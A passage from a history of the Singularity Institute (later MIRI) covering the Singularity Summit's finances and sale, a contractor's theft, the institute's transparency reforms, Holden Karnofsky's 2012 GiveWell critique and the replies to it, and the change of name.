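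A journalist who live-blogged the 2009 event for The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, gave a less friendly account. The journalist found Salamon's opening talk a fairly standard speech about promise and peril, but admitted that whether we might all kill ourselves was an important question. Anders Sandberg's "technical roadmap" for copying a brain into a computer seemed to the journalist to be a hodgepodge and not really a roadmap. The journalist had already published an article arguing that such a roadmap was a long way off, and was setting up a laptop during Sandberg's talk.

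The institute came to cite the Summit's speakers and attendance figures as credentials. In his letter at the front of the 2011 strategic plan, Vassar mentions about 1,000 attendees and coverage in *TIME*, *Forbes* and *The New York Times* before explaining what an intelligence explosion is. (MIRI's page on the Summit gives a lower figure of "over 800".) Later in the plan, the institute names Kurzweil, Douglas Hofstadter and Stephen Wolfram among its past speakers and says that famous speakers make it easier to recruit others.

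Karnofsky had already told the institute that this didn't persuade him, because many impressive people were loosely connected with it, for instance by speaking at the Summit, but few explicitly endorsed its mission or its ability to carry the mission out. He added that people who should understand the subject better than he did mostly seemed to ignore its arguments. The institute answered that he might not know of all its supporters, and that the two biggest were probably Thiel and Tallinn. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas, found none, and become a donor.

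This impressed Karnofsky, who said a conversation with Tallinn might push him towards changing his mind. But it didn't answer his objection about the speakers. Thiel and Tallinn were investors and entrepreneurs, not AI researchers, and their support counted because they had given money and said why, which most Summit speakers had not done. The institute made a better argument in the strategic plan, where it wrote that some speakers had later produced work relevant to its mission. Chalmers, a serious philosopher, is the clearest case. He spoke in 2009 and then, with the institute's help, wrote a paper on the Singularity that prompted a whole journal issue of responses, though taking up the question didn't amount to endorsing the institute.

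### What the Summit earned

*SIAI* (2011) found that all the institute's income from services since 2007 had come from the Summit, and that the Summit produced a surplus in 2010. A LessWrong user with no connection to the institute compiled these figures from its tax returns after reading about the Visiting Fellows and the Boot Camp. The institute's own descriptions fit this, as it called the Summit "(slightly) revenue-positive" in February 2011 and wrote that August that it was "beginning to yield a profit".

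The 2011 Summit did much better, at least on the figures the Singularity Institute gave in December. It raised over $300,000, a third from ticket sales, a third from Tallinn and a third from other donors during or just after the event. The institute gave no costs, so the profit is unknown. Donations brought in twice as much as tickets, so financially the Summit was at least as much a fundraising event as a conference, although some of the donors might have given anyway.

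The institute also tied it to its fundraising drives, in which a few large donors promised to match every gift from the public dollar for dollar, up to a limit.

| Drive | Matching funds | What the institute asked people to support |
|---|---|---|
| December 2010 to January 2011 | $125,000, from Tallinn and Edwin Evans | – |
| July to August 2011 | $125,000 | The research programme and the coming Summit |
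| Summer 2012 | $150,000 | The research programme and the coming Summit |
| December 2012 to January 2013 | $115,000 | The research programme |

In a single sentence of each summer appeal, the Institute asked for donations and told readers they could now register for the Summit. The 2011 appeal also listed the Summit first among the Institute's achievements, followed by two smaller Summits in Australia and Salt Lake City.

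The institute asked for donations to stage the Summit even though the event made money, which is a little strange. In its strategic plan, published a few weeks after the 2011 appeal, it wrote that the Summit could keep growing without additional funds. The most likely explanation is that it needed cash before the ticket money came in. In the same plan, it described recurring cash shortages when it had to meet payroll or rent event spaces, and conference organizers have to pay for a hall before they sell most of the tickets. The July donations may have covered a shortfall that ended by October.

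The Summit brought in donors, but Muehlhauser thought that Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long piece of fan fiction published free online, accounted for perhaps a quarter or a fifth of the money raised in the 2011 summer drive. He admitted that he hadn't expected it to have much effect.

### The sale

On 6 December 2012, Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Summit, the institute's brand and the singularity.org domain. Neither side published the price. Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded, taught business and government leaders about fast-moving technologies. The institute would need a new name and would help produce the Summit in some later years.

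Muehlhauser said in the press release that the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000. The money would help the institute expand its technical research, and it was looking for mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists. In the December newsletter he told supporters that the institute had largely spent 12 years building a movement, through the Summit, LessWrong and other programmes, and could now declare "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". Most of the proceeds would go into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team rather than daily operations, so the newsletter also carried an appeal for donations. The institute had tried out such a team in November, when Yudkowsky, Herreshoff, Barasz and Paul Christiano spent a week on one mathematical problem. The four estimated that their results were worth one to three papers.

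Joshua Fox, who had written papers as an institute associate, welcomed the sale. Timelines quotes him as saying the Summit "was always off-topic for SI". The buyer planned to expand the programme to cover energy, medicine, nanotechnology and design, but according to Timelines it did not continue the Summit in its original form.

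## Openness, the GiveWell critique and the change of name

From August 2011, the institute disclosed far more about its own workings. It published a strategic plan, took questions in public, sent out monthly reports and put its tax returns on a new website. While these changes were under way, on 11 May 2012, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell posted a long critique that advised donors not to give to the institute. The critique is unlikely to have prompted the reforms, which had begun nine months earlier, although Karnofsky and others had been asking awkward questions since 2010.

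### The theft and the first outside questions

Late in 2009 the institute discovered that someone with access to its accounts, apparently a contractor, had been stealing from it. It reported a loss of $118,803 on its tax return. That December Vassar told supporters by e-mail that the institute had trusted someone who took advantage of that trust, and that pending legal action limited what he could say. LessWrong readers were still asking for details in 2011.

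In June 2010, after several people had asked for his view, Karnofsky gave a short assessment of the institute on GiveWell's blog. He thought AI carried enormous risks and possible benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off, but he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors. In the comments that August he explained why the size of the stakes hadn't persuaded him. The institute seemed very unlikely to succeed, and he had no idea how unlikely. Giving on that basis felt to him like "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money by promising an absurdly large payoff that nobody can quite rule out. He preferred projects that were expected to produce some result fairly soon, because the results could reveal mistakes to correct.

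When Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray and others in February 2011, the institute had no immediate plans for extra money. He took this to mean it wasn't yet asking for a recommendation, and wondered instead whether to tell its existing donors to "hold" or "sell". He suggested that it prove itself with something outsiders would recognise as an achievement, perhaps a commercial program for speech recognition or translation. The institute was wary of releasing anything that might help others build AGI, but it called his wait-and-see attitude fair. It also agreed with him about Pascal's mugging and said it didn't use that argument.

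Louie Helm later protested on LessWrong that GiveWell had talked to an employee who knew nothing, and that calling the result an interview with the institute was a lie. He believed that Karnofsky had picked Murray because both came from New York, and that nobody senior had seen the notes before publication. But the notes open by stating that Murray and Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, had commented on and corrected them. Karnofsky added that Vassar had put him in touch with Murray and had also sent corrections. Helm thanked him and admitted that he hadn't known any of this. His complaint was wrong, but people at the institute seem not to have kept each other very well informed.

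In spring 2011 Brandon Reinhart had never given to the institute, but he had pledged enough to send one person to its Minicamp and was considering giving more. For *SIAI* he examined the institute's tax returns for 2002 to 2009. It had run a surplus in every year except 2008, but it depended heavily on a few large donors, and its reserves would not have covered a year's spending. He found two errors. One was less than five dollars. The other was an opening balance for 2006 about $70,000 lower than he expected, but later returns showed that no money was missing. Reinhart had expected to find the institute losing money, but he decided to give more than he had pledged. He asked it to itemise its programme costs and to report periodically on what its researchers were doing.

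His readers were more interested in the theft. One found it "totally embarrassing" that an organisation devoted to existential risk had fallen victim to such a mundane risk. Another reported that board members could now monitor the bank accounts online and reviewed the transactions at their monthly meetings. The board had also changed and now consisted of Vassar, Yudkowsky and three recent major donors.

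### A plan for reform

As one of his first projects as an intern, Muehlhauser wrote the institute's first strategic plan. He spent more than a hundred hours on it with the rest of the staff before the board ratified it. In the plan, published in August 2011, the Singularity Institute promised to become more transparent by following the guidelines of Charity Navigator, another charity evaluator. It would publish its tax forms and the results of an independent audit of its finances, and increase the number of independent board members to five. It would also publish policies on conflicts of interest, whistleblowers, record-keeping, privacy and officers' pay. It would communicate with donors more often, and staff would keep work logs for the board and executives to read.

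The plan came six months after the GiveWell interview, so Karnofsky's questions may have influenced it, but I can find no direct evidence that they did.

 The checklist came from Charity Navigator, and a whistleblower policy would not have given Karnofsky the impressive achievements he wanted to see.

Hours after becoming executive director in November 2011, Muehlhauser invited LessWrong users to send in questions about the institute, because he thought "transparency and communication are important". One user found it absurd that an organisation trying to build a superintelligence should simply ask for trust. Another asked why the board didn't publish its minutes. Muehlhauser replied that bare decisions would look arbitrary and that explaining each one would take too long. He also said that the institute had recovered some of the stolen money and expected a court date in January for most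 of the rest. Several people had urged him to answer in text, since video is slow to search and hard to quote, but he answered on video and supplied a transcript.

The monthly reports began in January 2012. The first, now online as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Progress Report, December 2011* (2012), opens with a comment Muehlhauser said he often heard from supporters, who admired the institute but had no idea what it was doing. He agreed that the institute had communicated badly. In December the staff settled the design of a new website, which a designer was already programming, and finished a donor database. They were training Jesse Liptrap, a long-time donor, as an outside treasurer. Tomer Kagan, head of the software company Quixey, had joined the board. The institute had also sent Reinhart its 2010 tax return so that he could update his study.

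Kevin Fischer joined the board the following month and Vassar formally gave up the presidency, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Progress Report, January 2012* (2012). The winter fundraiser was still about $30,000 short, and the institute asked readers to donate in support of its "recent efforts toward greater transparency, efficiency, and productivity". The institute was now presenting openness as a reason to donate, which matters when reading the reports because they list a great deal of activity and very few failures.

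### Karnofsky's critique

GiveWell had mostly limited itself to fields such as international aid, but in September 2011 it announced GiveWell Labs, a project that could consider any cause. On 11 May 2012 Karnofsky explained in a LessWrong post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, why GiveWell still did not plan to recommend the institute. GiveWell stood behind that conclusion, but he took sole responsibility for the post's arguments.

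Three of his objections concerned the institute's ideas:

- An AGI built to pursue "Friendly" goals would be extraordinarily dangerous even if a hundred experts had checked the theory. He put the chance of disaster above 90%, because one mistake could be fatal and nobody would have tested the theory by experiment.
- The institute neglected the difference between an *agent*, which acts to achieve a goal, and a *tool*, which works out the options and shows them to a person, as Google Maps does with routes. He thought tools were much safer and were also the normal way to build software. He had already made this case to Jaan Tallinn in the 2011 exchange that GiveWell published.
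- The institute's scenario depended on many uncertain assumptions. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

He concluded that the institute's theory would most likely have no effect, and that any effect it did have would increase the danger.

His case against the organisation started from the same complaint, that he had read a very large share of its publications without finding a clear answer to these objections. He counted this against the institute's competence, since raising awareness of AI risk was one of its main goals. He still saw too few impressive endorsements. People had mentioned Thiel and Kurzweil to him, but after watching both at Singularity Summits he suspected that they disagreed with the institute.

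He was particularly bothered that people around the institute seemed to think they were more rational than others. He had enjoyed most of Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, but thought they no more proved Yudkowsky rational than good essays on basketball would prove that their author could play. He expected people with such a high opinion of themselves to fault the reasoning of any critics they failed to convince. The staff also seemed to spend most of their time on LessWrong posts, rationality training and popular books, none of which obviously led to Friendly AI. The theft came to more than a fifth of the year's $541,080 budget, and he had seen no satisfactory public account of it.

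Karnofsky called the plan and the monthly updates improvements in transparency, but he still found no clear measures by which the institute had committed to being judged, apart from very basic goals like a new website and very vague ones like publishing more papers. He had a good impression of the new leaders and expected some improvement. He thought that, for the time being, withholding money would serve the institute's mission better than donating, and that donors who cared about existential risk could set money aside in a fund for later use.

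Muehlhauser read a draft and replied that the complaints were generally either correct, especially those about past competence, or "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing", and that he was working on both kinds. Karnofsky published this reply at the top of the post and counted it as a significant point in the institute's favour.

Readers of *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, a separate thread on the organisational half of his critique, disagreed about how much of it was new. One thought that most people on LessWrong already held these views and would find the critique a good summary but not persuasive. Another, who had often heard there that donating was a good idea, was "rather greatly persuaded" by Karnofsky.

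### The replies

Muehlhauser answered the same day with a list of changes since September 2011, including the donor database, the monthly reports, closer tracking of expenses and a nearly finished website. He claimed only that the institute was "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function". Yudkowsky argued that the institute could not have made such improvements without more money than it had in earlier years. Muehlhauser disagreed in the comments under Karnofsky's post. "Money wasn't the barrier to doing many of those things," he wrote. He pointed out that many of the improvements came straight out of *Nonprofits for Dummies*, and that when he first phoned the institute's advisers as executive director, most told him that nobody there had ever asked them for advice. His account supports Karnofsky's view of the institute's past. Yudkowsky later explained his earlier argument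 by saying that he had known he couldn't run the organisation, and that the funding had kept it going until it found someone who could.

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, thanked Karnofsky for the "rare gift" of a detailed and well-meant critique and answered only the argument about tools. Muehlhauser (2012) summed up that answer on 10 July in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*. He wrote that a tool could also cause havoc in ways its makers had not foreseen, so they would still need people trained to tell from a mathematical design what it would do in the real world. Those were the specialists the institute wanted to recruit. Muehlhauser added that Karnofsky's first objection depended on the second, about tools. If tools did not avoid the danger, then in his view Karnofsky had shown only that Friendly AI was very hard, which the institute had been saying for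 years.

He conceded more of the criticism of the organisation. He agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague, that it had not tried very hard to get endorsements, and that its people had often overestimated their own rationality. He said it had concentrated on building a movement because it lacked the money and people for a research team. Karnofsky replied that a broad mission like movement-building made it harder for donors to check results, so they needed more confidence in the organisation, and he did not think its achievements justified that confidence.

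The accounts came up again in the comments on *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*. A reader had shown the critique to a friend studying accounting, who said he would never donate to an organisation without audited statements. Muehlhauser replied that the institute first needed donations to hire a bookkeeper who could get its books in good enough order for an audit. He doubted that many charities of its size had audits, and Yudkowsky said that the institute had recently passed an examination by the tax authority. One participant in the board's discussion of the theft said that they had expected donors to punish them for reporting it. They reported it anyway, partly out of honesty and partly because embezzlers tend to move from one charity to the next until somebody prosecutes.

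Karnofsky did change his mind, but much more because of what he learned about AI experts than because of the institute's reforms. Karnofsky (2016) explained this on 6 September 2016 in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, a summary of Open Philanthropy's longer *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012 he had assumed that experts ignored the institute because they had good counterarguments, probably to do with tools and agents. After moving to San Francisco in 2013 he met more people who worked on AI, and found that they were largely uninterested in the institute's concerns but had no concrete reasons to dismiss them. The reception of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* surprised him further, since its message seemed to him very similar to the institute's. He also came to think that agents might be easier to build than tools. He listed as a lesser factor that MIRI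 had "improved its operations", particularly by addressing its lack of focus.

### The new site and the plan's promises

The redesigned site opened at singularity.org in June 2012, about six weeks after the critique and at least six months after work on it began. In the July newsletter, MIRI describes a site reorganised around six main pages, on the institute itself, its activities, its research, media material, ways to help and donations. Staff had sorted the research papers into three categories, moved most of them to a common template and checked the references by hand. A new transparency page offered Muehlhauser's question sessions, policy documents and tax forms going back to 2000.

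In the same newsletter, the institute said it had achieved "most of the near-term goals" of the 2011 plan and gave eleven examples. The table lists the promises about openness and organisation alongside what the institute reported.

| Promise in August 2011 | Position in July 2012 |
|---|---|
| Publish tax forms | Done |
| Publish a conflict-of-interest policy | Done |
| Publish whistleblower, record-keeping, privacy and pay policies | Not named, but possibly among the "standard organizational policies" on the site |
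| Publish independently audited accounts | Not mentioned; according to Muehlhauser, the books were not ready for an audit |
| Grow to five independent board members | Not mentioned, though Kagan and Fischer had joined |
| List board members on the website | Not mentioned |
| Redesign the main website | Done |
| Communicate more regularly with donors | Done, through monthly reports |
| Encourage a separate organisation for rationality training | Well advanced |

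The list was only a selection, so a missing item was not necessarily a failure. The board may have reached its target, if the three donors of 2011 were still on it and counted as independent. But the audit was the only promise that would have had an outsider vouch for the institute's finances, and after the theft it was arguably the most important. The institute had completed the items that only required putting documents online. Several of its other successes, such as having "made progress in decision theory", were too vague for anyone to show that it had failed, which was Karnofsky's complaint about the plan. Yudkowsky had not met the more definite goal of finishing his rationality books, which were on hold until a professional author could take them over.

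Moving rationality training into a separate organisation was a more substantial change. By December 2011 the institute had concluded that teaching rationality and studying AI risk under one name confused people, and Anna Salamon led the work on a new organisation. By July 2012 the new organisation was called the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) and had its own website and tax-exempt status. The institute expected it to separate fully later that year. CFAR planned to test the long-term effects of its training in randomised trials, a more ambitious version of what the Boot Camp had promised. The split also addressed part of Karnofsky's complaint about the institute's activities, although the institute had announced it nine months before he posted.

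### A new name

The institute needed a new name because it had sold its brand along with the Summit. In January 2013 it announced the name "Machine Intelligence Research Institute". This name referred to AI again and avoided the word "Singularity", whose meaning Muehlhauser thought had broadened.

Some LessWrong readers suspected that the old name had become an embarrassment. Muehlhauser had given them some grounds in his reply to Karnofsky the previous July. He wrote that AI risk reminded people of science fiction and apocalyptic religion, and that the institute had acquired "some bad reputation" that a new organisation would be better off without. He also admitted that many people thought the institute's whole case depended on a sudden intelligence explosion, and that its name had encouraged this belief. The sale made a new name necessary, but the institute had reasons to want one anyway.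 When intelligence.org opened in February 2013, it put research first, in line with the pivot Muehlhauser had announced in December.
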